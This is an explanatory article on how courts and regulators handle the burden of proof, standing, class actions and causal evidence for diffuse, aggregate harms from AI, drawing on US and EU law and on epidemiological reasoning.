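# Burden of proof for diffuse, aggregate harms from AI in courts and regulation

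## What burden of proof means and what makes a harm diffuse

The burden of proof is the legal duty to establish a disputed fact. In most claims for compensation it falls on the person who complains of a harm, and a claimant who cannot meet it gets nothing, even if the complaint is true. The burden is rarely hard to meet after a collision between two cars, because there is a time, a place, a driver and a repair bill. Diffuse harms, such as those from smog, are much harder to prove. They are large in total but small for each person, and they have many contributing causes and no single responsible event.

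Some harms that researchers expect from artificial intelligence are diffuse. Crowding out happens when AI output replaces human work, a few commissions at a time. Epistemic pollution is a decline in the reliability of shared information caused by many small false, careless or synthetic contributions. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and state as AI replaces human participation. Anyone who brings a claim about such a harm to a court or regulator faces rules of proof that developed largely around accidents.

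### Two burdens and three standards

The term "burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for a court to decide an issue at all, and a party who fails to meet it loses by default. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) credits the classic statement of the difference to an 1890 article by James Thayer. A plaintiff in a US civil case normally starts with both burdens, but a legislature can shift one without the other. A developer that must produce some evidence of safety is in a much easier position than one that must convince a court its product did no harm.

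Three standards of proof cover most US cases. Preponderance of the evidence, the usual civil standard, requires that a claim be more likely true than not. Clear and convincing evidence applies to weightier civil decisions, such as committing someone to a hospital against their will. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt governs criminal trials. Theorists surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* translate these into probabilities of more than 50%, roughly 75 to 80%, and about 95%. A jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder in 1995 under the criminal standard, and the victim's family then won a civil suit over the same killing under the lower civil standard. By Kaplow's account, continental European courts have no clearly distinct standards for civil and criminal cases, and they phrase the test in terms of the judge's own belief.

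What the plaintiff has to prove depends on the claim. Negligence, the standard claim for careless injury, has four elements: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would, the breach caused the harm, and the plaintiff suffered damage of a kind the law compensates. If a driver runs a red light and injures someone, the duty and the breach are obvious, and medical records usually establish causation and damage. But every element, especially causation, is open to argument when the defendant is a company whose model wrote a small fraction of the web's text.

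Harm is harder to prove when it depends on a long causal chain. If two independent claims are each 70% likely, there is only a 49% chance that both are true. Yet common law courts seem to let a plaintiff win by proving each element separately, which philosophers treat as a paradox. Courts may not be as lenient about the steps within one element. Suppose a plaintiff has to show that a model produced a false article, that a search engine ranked it highly, that readers believed it, and that their belief cost the plaintiff money. If each step is 80% likely and independent of the others, the whole chain is about 41% likely, so a judge who asks whether the model caused the loss should answer no.

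The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce. Good records push the probability that a claim is true towards zero or one, so the result is the same whichever side carries the burden. If poor records leave the probability somewhere in the middle, the side without the burden wins. Evidence may be missing because nobody has run the study, or because the defendant has it and the plaintiff does not. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), a paper on accountability for machine learning, calls this second gap the "opacity burden of proof" and argues that it can defeat a claim even where the harm was plainly foreseeable.

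When a court declines to award compensation, it decides that the plaintiff will bear the loss alone. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, contrast this with criminal law, where a court that declines to convict punishes nobody. If the harm is diffuse, the public bears the loss when a claim fails.

Claimants who find evidence of a diffuse harm will mostly find statistics, and people have long been uneasy about verdicts that rest on statistics alone. In an example from 1971, a bus runs down Mrs Brown, who is colour-blind, in a town where one company, Blue Bus, owns 80% of the buses. A Blue Bus probably hit her, yet most people think she should not win on that figure alone. (The example follows a real Massachusetts case of 1945.) A few writers call this reluctance a bias, since eyewitnesses are often wrong too, but most try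 to justify it. One justification in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that a company that pays because of its market share has no more reason to be careful than before, which bears directly on an industry with a few large developers. Relative risk, which epidemiologists use to compare exposed with unexposed people, raises a similar difficulty when a court has to decide about one person.

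### The cost of the two mistakes

The usual argument for drawing the civil line at 50% comes from decision theory. A decision-maker who is unsure can go wrong in two ways. Let C1 be the cost of acting wrongly, for instance by making a harmless developer pay or by keeping a harmless product off the market. Let C2 be the cost of failing to act when the harm is real. If p is the probability that the harm is real, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and holding back has an expected cost of p × C2. Acting is cheaper when p × C2 exceeds (1 − p) × C1, which rearranges to

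p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

John Kaplan presented this rule to lawyers in 1968. He wrote it as P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Di is the disutility of convicting an innocent person and Dg is the disutility of acquitting a guilty one. This is the same rule with Di in place of C1 and Dg in place of C2. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If acting wrongly is nine times as bad as failing to act, the threshold is 90%, which is roughly how people think about criminal convictions. If failing to act is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%.

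US judges defend the preponderance standard by treating mistakes in either direction as equally serious. Justice Harlan wrote in 1970 that in a private suit for damages, a mistaken verdict for the defendant is generally no more serious than one for the plaintiff. Another argument for the 50% threshold is that it minimizes the expected rate of wrong decisions, whatever the mix of cases, provided every mistake counts the same.

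With a diffuse harm, the cost of failing to restrict a harmful product (C2) depends on whose losses the decision-maker counts. Suppose a product may be costing 100 million people one dollar each, and restricting it would waste $25 million if it turned out to be harmless. A regulator who counts everyone's losses should restrict the product if the probability of harm is above 20%. A judge hearing one user's claim considers only that user's one-dollar loss, and applies the 50% standard regardless of the amount. If the evidence makes the harm 30% likely, the regulator should impose the restriction, but the user would lose the lawsuit.

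Kaplow doubts that the 50% threshold is well justified. He finds that judges and textbooks defend it mainly by saying there is no reason to choose any other number. He would instead ask how much harm a given threshold deters and how much useful activity it discourages. He compares this to medicine, where a doctor deciding whether to operate weighs the benefits of surgery for the sick against its harms to the healthy, and would think it absurd to operate whenever disease was more likely than not. He adds that the comparison fits rules about future conduct closely but liability less well, because people adjust their behaviour to liability rules in advance. This kind of weighing is therefore a decent guide for a regulator deciding whether to allow a product, but a rougher one for a court awarding damages.

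A low threshold is also hard to justify when a decision assigns blame. Günther (2026) points out in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* that a judge who convicts at a probability below one half convicts someone they think is probably innocent. His account of criminal trials gives weight only to retributive justice and the avoidance of undeserved punishment, and it keeps the threshold above 50% in every case. This is a good objection to a low threshold for findings of guilt, but it has much less force for an order to run more tests or a levy on a whole industry, because neither accuses anyone of a crime. Preventive criminal sanctions are an awkward middle case because a court restrains a person over an offence that has not happened. Jellema (2025) examines the same calculation for these sanctions in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*.

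Somebody still has to estimate C1 and C2. An advocate who can assert a large enough C2 can justify acting on almost no evidence, and nobody has a settled estimate for harms that may take decades to build up.

### Five features of a diffuse harm

Diffuseness comes in degrees and has five features: each person loses little, many people lose, many actors contribute, the harm builds up slowly, and there is no clean baseline (a comparable group or period without the suspected cause).

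Most of these weaken a claim in ways that *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) sets out for EU law. A small loss creates what she calls the threshold problem, where a challenge costs more than the loss is worth, so nobody brings one. The contributors can be hard to tell apart, whether they are components of one system, people in the organisation that runs it, or the many organisations that run similar systems. Delay makes the harm harder to connect to the practice. Researchers face the baseline problem before lawyers do. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) notes that anyone measuring gradual change has to choose an outcome, a duration and a baseline, whereas a test of a single AI answer often has a clear target. Unexposed people are also getting harder to find. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026)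 puts the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more.

Crowding out is the least diffuse of the three AI harms. It has many victims, many contributors and a fairly slow build-up, but an individual loss can be severe enough to sue over, as when an illustrator loses half her commissions. Sales and earnings records from before generative AI also provide a rough baseline, though recessions and changes in taste can affect sales and earnings too.

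Epistemic pollution has all five features. One synthetic product review does almost no harm to each reader. The contributors include the firms that build models, the people who prompt them and the platforms that spread the results. Nobody kept a general measure of how reliable public information was before the models arrived.

Gradual disempowerment also has all five, though the individual loss may begin as a gain. Employers save money by letting software screen job applicants, and ministries save money by letting it draft rules. The people who eventually lose influence are among those who gave it away, and it is unclear how much human influence should count as normal.

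### Harm without a culprit

In 2019, people commonly sorted AI risks into misuse, where somebody uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus attention on the last step of a causal chain. They added structural risk, where a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings. Their example is the European railway system of 1914, whose interlocking schedules, on one reading of history, pushed governments into all-or-nothing mobilisation even though the trains ran as intended. Their AI examples include labour displacement.

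Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations, a change in one actor's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. This gives a defendant a strong argument that its conduct was not a but-for cause, meaning a cause without which the harm would not have happened. Structural causes do not always produce diffuse harm, though. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, after engineers under pressure to impress a new chief executive had switched off the emergency brake. The pressure was structural, but a claimant could still identify the victim, the date and the company.

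Smuha turns a similar concern into a legal category, societal harm, which damages an interest that society holds as a whole. She distinguishes it from individual harm and from collective harm, which is the sum of individual harms within a group. A biased facial recognition system harms the people it misidentifies, but it also damages everyone's interest in equal treatment, including that of people it never scans. EU law mostly gives remedies to the person directly affected, who may never learn of the harm or may have consented to the practice for convenience. Her proposals borrow from environmental law, where members of the public can invoke some protections without showing personal harm. She concedes that the analogy is imperfect because an oil spill is far easier to measure than damage to the rule of law.

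*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies the same idea at the largest scale. Its accumulative hypothesis is that an AI catastrophe could come without one decisive event, as lower-severity disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor. Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, with badly polluted information, pervasive surveillance and nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs gone. It shows how accumulation could work but doesn't measure whether it is happening. Claimants would probably find harm from AI harder to prove than the climate comparison suggests. Experts can add up shares of emissions because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same whoever emits it, but there is no unit for measuring one company's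 contribution to public mistrust.

More recent work examines why institutions miss such harms. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025), a theoretical working paper, argues that rules built on risk categories tend to push harm into less visible places while formal compliance improves. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, says that EU regulation focuses on individual harm, identifiable incidents and clear causality, and that a lawful system that steers behaviour by ranking and nudging may involve none of these. The agency calls for stronger enforcement of existing acts and better data access for regulators, rather than new legislation.

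Li and colleagues agree that safety assessments neglect harms that develop over a long history of use, but they caution that an association over time does not prove that the use caused the harm. If a person grows more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be contributing to the isolation, the person may be turning to it because of the isolation, or both. They also cite studies in which people felt less lonely just after using an AI companion.

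People disagree about how new the legal difficulty is. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing fault in AI systems, courts routinely handle complex causation in environmental and pharmaceutical cases and can divide liability by each party's contribution. This helps when many parties contributed to a harm, but somebody must first prove the harm, and dividing liability doesn't help them do that when there is no baseline for comparison.

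Bengio and colleagues leave the matter open. They note that tort, criminal and contract law already apply to AI companies, and that some experts expect liability to be important in protecting victims. But harms are difficult to trace to specific design choices, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. Responsibility is also spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and AI agents that work with less human oversight add to the uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers that has the same form as Kaplan's rule. Acting too early (the C1 mistake) can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data (the C2 mistake) can leave society open to serious harm.

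## Who can sue when everyone is harmed a little

However strong the evidence of a harm, a judge cannot act on it until someone with the right to sue brings a case. US lawyers call this right "standing". The requirement comes from Article III of the Constitution, which lets federal judges decide only "cases" and "controversies". If the plaintiff lacks standing, the court dismisses the case without considering what the defendant did.

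### An injury of one's own

The federal test has three parts, which Justice Kavanaugh restated in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). The plaintiff must have suffered an injury or be likely to suffer one soon, the defendant's conduct must be its likely cause, and a ruling for the plaintiff must be likely to redress it. The injury must be concrete, meaning real rather than abstract, and particularized, meaning it affects the plaintiff personally. Even strong disapproval of what a company or an agency does is not an injury.

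The leading case is *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A conservation group challenged a rule that let federal agencies fund projects abroad without checking whether they threatened endangered species. Two of its members swore that they had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka to look for wildlife and meant to go back. Neither had made any plans, and the Court held that an intention to return some day was too vague to show an imminent injury. Justice Kennedy, who agreed with the result, conceded that requiring them to buy airline tickets might seem trivial.

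In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5–4 to split a group of plaintiffs in two. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold businesses a service that compared customers' names with a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The service compared only first and last names, so it marked innocent people as a "potential match". A class of 8,185 people sued under a statute that lets consumers collect $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation without proving financial loss. A jury found for all of them, and an appeals court approved about $40 million.

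In TransUnion v. Ramirez, the Supreme Court held that only 1,853 of the 8,185 class members had standing to sue over false alerts in their credit files. TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses, and telling a third party that someone may be a terrorist closely resembles defamation, which courts have long treated as a real injury. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but TransUnion had not sent those files to any business during the seven months the case covered. Congress had given them a right to sue, but the majority held that the breach of a statutory right is not an injury in itself. They also could not get damages for the risk that the alert would spread later. A risk can support a request for an injunction if it is imminent and substantial, but a plaintiff who wants damages has to show that the harm occurred or that the risk itself hurt them.

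In TransUnion v. Ramirez, the Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm does not by itself give someone standing to seek damages in federal court. This rule would exclude many people whom AI systems put at risk. Suppose a chatbot would describe thousands of people as criminals if anyone asked about them. Only the people someone had asked about would resemble the 1,853 class members in TransUnion who had standing because their misleading credit reports were sent to third parties. A worker who sought damages in federal court for a higher chance of redundancy would probably fail for the same reason until they lost the job.

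Causation is harder to show when a harm depends on other people's choices. The plaintiffs in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* were doctors and medical associations who opposed abortion and wanted the Food and Drug Administration to restore limits on mifepristone, an abortion drug. They neither prescribed nor used it. The doctors argued that looser rules would send them more patients with complications, taking up their time and raising their insurance costs. The Court unanimously rejected this argument. It distinguished speculative links, where nobody can predict how third parties will react, from attenuated ones, where the effects are predictable but too remote. It added that doctors have never been able to challenge the loosening of a safety rule merely because it might bring more patients to their emergency rooms.

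The medical associations also pointed to the money they had spent on studies and public education about the drug. The Court answered that an organisation cannot gain standing through such spending. A fact-checking charity overwhelmed by synthetic news would face the same objection. It could reply that the synthetic news interfered directly with its services. The Court accepted a similar argument in 1982 but has been careful not to extend that ruling.

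The plaintiffs also argued that if they could not sue, perhaps nobody could. The Court said that this is no reason to find standing and that some issues belong to the political process. This makes it harder to sue over epistemic pollution or gradual disempowerment, where often no one person has lost enough to have standing. Standing should be easier to establish for crowding out, since the Court has long accepted economic injuries to competitors, suppliers and customers.

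### Injuries that many people share

A plaintiff can have standing even if millions of others have suffered the same injury. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Federal Election Com'n v. Akins* (1998), a group of voters wanted the election regulator to classify AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying organisation, as a political committee, which would have required it to publish its donors and campaign spending. The regulator refused, and argued that the voters had only a general grievance. The Court let them sue because they lacked specific information that, on their reading, a statute entitled them to, and that would have helped them judge candidates.

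Justia's *Substantial Interest*, a guide to the case law, describes an earlier group who, unlike the voters, could not sue. They objected to members of Congress holding commissions in the military reserves, and the Court turned them away because their only interest was one that every citizen has in constitutional government. Both cases affected an enormous number of people, but the voters could name something that they themselves lacked.

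*Akins* may give legislators a tool against epistemic pollution. If a statute entitled readers to know which articles a machine had written, a reader denied that information might have standing, as the voters in that case did. In *TransUnion*, however, everyone in the class also complained that the company had mailed them required information in the wrong format, and the Court let only Sergio Ramirez, the named plaintiff, pursue that claim because there was no evidence that anyone else had even opened the letters. A reader would therefore need to show that the missing information made some difference to them.

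*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is more helpful on small contributions to a harm. The Environmental Protection Agency had declined to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and Massachusetts sued because rising seas were taking state-owned coastal land. The agency argued that new American cars added too little to the world's emissions for regulation to matter. The Court disagreed by five votes to four. It noted that US transport produced more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide, and it held that slowing the harm was sufficient redress, even if regulation could not stop it.

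That decision probably helps private plaintiffs less than it helped Massachusetts. The majority said that states deserve "special solicitude" when judges assess their standing, though in 2023 three justices suggested that lower courts should stop relying on that idea. Congress had also given the state a specific right to challenge the agency's refusal, and the state was asking the agency to reconsider rather than seeking money from a polluter.

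### Ten million losses of two dollars

Even with standing, most victims of a diffuse harm have no reason to sue. Suppose an AI shopping assistant steers ten million users towards slightly overpriced products, and each loses $2. Together they have lost $20 million, but nobody will pay a court fee of about $400 to recover $2. AI also makes larger claims uneconomic. A plaintiff with a $50,000 claim might, for example, have to spend $80,000 on experts to test the system and lawyers to fight for access to confidential code.

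In the US, one or a few people can bring a class action on behalf of everyone in the same position. In a class action for damages, members are included unless they opt out. If the shopping case recovered the full $20 million and the judge awarded the lawyers a quarter, they would receive $5 million and each user would get $1.50, less the cost of sending it. That hardly helps the users, but losing $20 million gives the company a reason not to do it again.

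Many customers have signed away the right to join a class action. Since 2011 the Supreme Court has enforced contract terms that require consumers to arbitrate their claims individually, and an AI company can put such a term in its user agreement. Illustrators who have lost work to a model, or people about whom it generates false statements, may never have accepted that agreement.

A class must also share at least one question whose answer helps resolve every member's claim, and in most damages cases the shared questions must outweigh the individual ones. *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) made a shared question harder to show. About 1.5 million women alleged that Wal-Mart paid and promoted them less than men. The company left those decisions largely to local managers, and the majority found nothing connecting the millions of separate decisions. It also rejected a plan to try a sample of the claims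 and apply the average result to the rest, which Justice Scalia called "Trial by Formula".

Five years later, in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo*, the Court accepted an average as evidence. Workers at a pork plant in Iowa sued for pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had not recorded that time, so an expert analysed 744 videotaped observations and estimated an average of 18 minutes a day in some departments and about 21 in another. A jury awarded the class $2.9 million. The Supreme Court upheld the award because each worker could have relied on the same study if he had sued alone, whereas a woman at Wal-Mart could not have won her own case with figures about other managers' decisions.

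Tyson's gap in the evidence counted against it because employers have a legal duty to record working time. To make the same argument against an AI developer that keeps no logs, a plaintiff would need to find a similar duty that applies to the developer.

Standing is a problem again at this stage because every class member must have it to recover damages. The law firm briefing *Supreme Court Limits Standing for Statutory Claims* (Paul, Weiss) notes that *TransUnion* did not settle whether every member needs standing before a judge certifies the class. The Supreme Court took up a related question in *Labcorp v. Davis* in 2025 but dismissed the case without answering it.

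### One algorithm, many victims

AI can supply the common decision that the women who sued Wal-Mart lacked. If a company replaces thousands of managers with one screening system, applicants can all point to the same design and the same decision to use it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in 2025 provisionally allowed a nationwide group action by applicants aged 40 and over who say that Workday's software screened them out. Tenants have similarly argued that pricing software replaced the separate judgments of many landlords.

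Personalised systems make it harder to decide many people's claims together. A bank that once gave every customer the same leaflet may now use a chatbot that tells each of them something different. If customers claim the bank misled them, a judge may have to read the conversations one by one. Many chatbots also vary their answers at random, so two customers with the same finances who ask the same question can get different advice.

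Legislators can make group claims easier by placing liability on the developer instead of the business that uses the model, because training happens once and affects everyone in the same way, while the facts of each use differ. Similarly, authors suing over copyright can litigate copying during training as a group more easily than the output of individual prompts.

A law can also ban a practice whatever its results. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant argued that an AI assessment of his video interview amounted to a lie detector test, which Massachusetts bars employers from requiring. On that theory, every applicant who took the test has a claim, and nobody needs to work out who would otherwise have got the job. Illinois's biometric privacy law similarly lets people sue companies that collect their face scans or fingerprints without consent.

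A law that removes the need to prove individual harm makes a class easier to form, but it also makes federal standing harder to establish, because after *TransUnion* a plaintiff who shows only that a company broke such a law may have no concrete injury. Plaintiffs can avoid this problem in state courts, which are not bound by Article III. Justice Thomas wrote in his *TransUnion* dissent that state courts might become the only place to bring these claims. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court let a mother sue a theme park that had taken her teenage son's thumbprint, although she alleged no harm beyond the violation of state law.

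Some harms can be detected only across a group. Suppose a biased hiring filter rejects 6,000 women and an unbiased one would have rejected 5,000. The bias caused 1,000 of the rejections, but the probability that it caused any particular woman's rejection is only one in six, well short of the civil standard of proof. Running the applications through a fairer filter may not identify those 1,000 women either, since two equally accurate and unbiased filters can disagree about the same person. One proposed solution, taken from mass injury litigation, is to calculate the total loss and pay every rejected woman a sixth of what a proven victim would receive. The employer then pays for the harm it did, although no victim gets full compensation and 5,000 women get money for a loss they did not suffer. Courts have been reluctant to adopt this approach without legislation.

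Removing one person's posts from a large training dataset would leave the model as profitable as before, but removing everyone's might make it unsaleable. Contributors can therefore say as a group, but not individually, that the developer's profits depended on them. US law has no general doctrine that gives a class a claim when none of its members has one. A legislature could create such a doctrine, or a judge could extend a flexible remedy such as unjust enrichment, which makes defendants give up profits they should not have made.

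### Suits by states and by associations

State attorneys general avoid many of these obstacles. A state can sue over damage to the health or economic well-being of its population, and consumer protection statutes often let it seek penalties without showing that any particular customer lost money. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so a $2 overcharge repeated over many sales can support a substantial case. The state doesn't need a certified class, and its residents' arbitration agreements don't bind it. It can usually demand documents before suing, which helps when the company holds the evidence. States have used such powers against Meta and OpenAI.

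Public enforcement depends on an official's priorities and budget, and the penalties may go to the state instead of the victims. Colorado's 2024 AI law required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but only the attorney general could enforce it. Colorado replaced that law in May 2026, as *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026) notes. The paper distinguishes an agency's duty from a right that an affected person can invoke, and it finds a duty without such a right in North Carolina's rules for its own AI systems. The state tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the document containing that instruction states that it creates no enforceable right.

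EU law gives associations a larger role. A 2020 directive, which has applied since June 2023, requires every member state to let approved bodies, typically consumer organisations, sue businesses that break any of a long list of EU laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. An association that wants an injunction does not have to prove that any consumer lost anything or that the business was careless. Under this rule, an association seeking an injunction on behalf of the 6,332 people whom the US Supreme Court turned away would not have had to show that any of them was injured.

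Compensation is harder to win. The association must still prove loss and causation under national law, and each member state decides whether consumers have to opt in. An opt-in rule works badly for small losses because few people will fill in a form to recover €2. The losing side generally pays the winner's costs, which is a serious risk for a charity. The directive also covers only consumers, so it doesn't help a freelance illustrator who loses business clients. Some national laws go further. Dutch law lets a foundation sue to protect a general interest, and the environmental group Urgenda used it to bring a climate case against the Dutch government.

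These routes partly address Smuha's complaint that EU remedies depend on the person directly affected. But a claim still requires a breach of one of the listed laws, so a lawful product that slowly reduces human influence is not covered.

### Which AI disputes reach a federal judge

Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, examined which disputes reach a written federal opinion. They searched the US government's online repository, most recently in April 2026, for opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence or machine learning in their first ten pages. After removing 168 irrelevant results from 727, they had 559 opinions from 2006 to 2026. They developed topics by hand and used GPT-5 to sort most of the opinions into them. A manual check of 50 opinions showed close agreement, with a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

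In 217 of the opinions, AI was only a tool in the litigation, such as when someone filed a document written by a chatbot. Of the other 342, 135 concerned intellectual property, 86 consumer protection, 43 data protection, 38 negligence and other harmful conduct, 22 discrimination and 18 competition. Only 37 opinions came from class actions. The researchers' initial list of policy problems included the displacement of labour, but they found too few cases to keep it as a category.

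They then compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported failures and harms.

| Kind of incident | Recorded incidents | Closest topic in court opinions |
|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | No clear counterpart |
| Discrimination and unequal performance | 147 | Discrimination (22 opinions) |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 84 | No clear counterpart |
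| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 2 | Intellectual property (135 opinions) |

The two kinds of incident with no clear counterpart make up about 35% of the database. Only two entries concern the devaluation of human effort. The database records events, and work that disappears one commission at a time rarely produces an event to record. Crowding out and gradual disempowerment can therefore be missing from both the courts and the database.

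The comparison is rough because one person matched the database's categories to the legal ones, a single lawsuit can produce several opinions, and the search would miss an opinion in which the judge wrote "algorithm" throughout. The comparison also leaves out settlements and state courts, where some claims that fail the federal test can continue.

The gap has other causes besides standing. Yu and Hutson describe defendants who defeat claims by invoking arbitration clauses, arguing that the court has no jurisdiction over them, or relying on Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Force v. Facebook*, an appeals court used Section 230 to dismiss claims that Facebook's recommendations had promoted content linked to terrorist attacks, so it never decided whether the recommendations had caused any harm. Plaintiffs adapt by choosing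 claims with a clearer legal basis, so someone harmed by what a system produces may sue over how the company collected its data or advertised the product.

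## Proving that an exposure causes harm, in a population and in one person

A plaintiff who has standing still has to prove causation. For diffuse harms, the closest precedents are lawsuits over chemicals and drugs. *Scientific Evidence of Factual Causation* (Gold, Green and Sanders, 2016), a teaching module for law students, contrasts these with accident cases, where witnesses can often see what caused a crash. Nobody can see a chemical cause cancer, which may appear decades after the exposure, so the plaintiff has to infer the cause, mostly from what happened to other people.

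### General and specific causation

US courts split causation into two questions. General causation is whether an exposure can cause a type of harm, and specific causation is whether it caused a particular person's harm. The plaintiff has to prove both.

Most of the evidence comes from epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for federal judges, says that epidemiologists can answer only the general question of whether an exposure causes a disease in a population, not whether it caused one person's disease. In the 1950s, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers. This finding helped to establish that smoking causes lung cancer, but it could not show which of the smokers with lung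 cancer would have developed it anyway.

Even proving that an exposure causes harm in a population takes more than a difference between two groups. Florida's death rate, for example, is about three times Alaska's because Floridians are older. An expert has to consider whether chance, a flaw in the study or some other difference between the groups could explain the result.

A few diseases have only one cause, so a correct diagnosis also shows what made a particular person ill. Only asbestos causes asbestosis, for example. AI harms can't be traced to their cause this way, because loneliness, lost commissions and mistrust of the news were all common before chatbots existed.

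### How judges screen experts

Two groups of lawsuits shaped how American judges treat this evidence. In the first, Vietnam veterans sued the makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide containing dioxin that US forces had sprayed over Vietnam. They blamed it for their illnesses and for birth defects in their children. The manufacturers settled for $180 million in 1984, just before trial. Judge Jack Weinstein approved the settlement, although he thought the evidence of causation was weak. A year later he dismissed the claims of veterans who had opted out of the class, because they had no reliable evidence that the herbicide had made them ill.

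Weinstein wrote that a government agency may ban a substance even if the probability that it causes harm is very low, whereas a court requires a probability above 50%. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), a post on a defence lawyer's blog, quotes the passage. To show how the 50% rule would affect a diffuse harm, Weinstein imagined a product whose users would normally develop 1,000 cancers but had developed 1,100. Experts might agree that the product had caused about 100 of them, but no one would recover anything because nobody could say which 100.

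The second group of lawsuits concerned Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug that Merrell Dow withdrew in 1983 after parents blamed it for birth defects. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, the company's expert reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none found that the drug caused malformations. The families' experts relied on animal and laboratory tests, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of the published data. The lower courts excluded their testimony because scientists did not generally accept those methods as proof.

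In 1993 the Supreme Court replaced the general acceptance test with a broader one. A trial judge must now decide whether an expert's method is reliable, and may ask whether the theory can be tested and has been peer reviewed, how often the method gives wrong results, and how widely scientists accept it. The families won that argument but lost the case when it returned to the appeals court. The judges there excluded their experts again, partly because none of them could show that Bendectin more than doubled the risk of a birth defect.

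Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the test. A December 2023 amendment expressly requires a party calling an expert to show the judge that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably. The drafters explained that many judges had wrongly left those questions to juries. The rule gives the plaintiff a second burden of persuasion, before trial. If the judge excludes the plaintiff's only causation expert, the plaintiff cannot meet the burden of production, so the case usually ends there.

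Tortini praises Judge Nancy Rosenstengel's 97-page ruling under the amended rule, which followed four days of hearings on claims that the weedkiller paraquat causes Parkinson's disease. She excluded the plaintiffs' statistician, and the test cases failed. Judges now have a new edition of their manual, *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025), which includes a guide to artificial intelligence. It also had a chapter on climate science, but the Federal Judicial Center has removed it from its version, according to Tortini's *The Reference Manual’s Chapter on Expert Witness Testimony Admissibility* (2026).

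### From relative risk to attributable fraction

The doubling requirement in the Bendectin case comes from simple arithmetic. Let R0 be the rate of a disease among unexposed people and R1 the rate among exposed people. The relative risk, RR, is R1/R0. If the two groups are otherwise alike and the exposure really is a cause, the exposed group would have had the rate R0 without it. The extra rate is therefore R1 − R0. Dividing this by R1 gives the share of cases in the exposed group that would not have occurred without the exposure:

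attributable fraction among the exposed = (R1 − R0)/R1 = (RR − 1)/RR.

Green and colleagues give an example in which 40 of 100 exposed people fall ill, compared with 20 of 200 unexposed people. The rates are 40% and 10%, so the relative risk is 4 and the attributable fraction is 3/4. Without the exposure, 10 of the 100 exposed people would have fallen ill instead of 40.

A regulator may want the same figure for a whole population, including people with no exposure. Suppose a share p of N people are exposed. Without the exposure there would be N × R0 cases. The exposure adds p × N × R0 × (RR − 1) more. Dividing the extra cases by the total gives

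attributable fraction in the population = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1)).

The first formula exceeds one half only when the relative risk exceeds 2. Above this point, some courts conclude that the exposure more likely than not caused an exposed person's disease, and they let the case go to a jury. Others go further and treat 2 as a minimum, as the Texas Supreme Court did in a 1997 Bendectin case. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists federal rulings from Arizona, New York and California that refer to the same threshold.

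A third group of judges treats the relative risk as one piece of evidence among several. A federal judge in New Jersey wrote in 2002 that a relative risk of 2 is "not so much a password to a finding of causation". This seems the better view, because facts about the plaintiff can change the odds. Suppose an exposure adds 50 cases to every 100 that would have occurred anyway, a relative risk of 1.5, and that an inherited condition accounts for half of those 100. For a plaintiff without the condition, we compare the 50 extra cases with only 50 background cases, so any relative risk above 1.5 would make the exposure the more likely cause.

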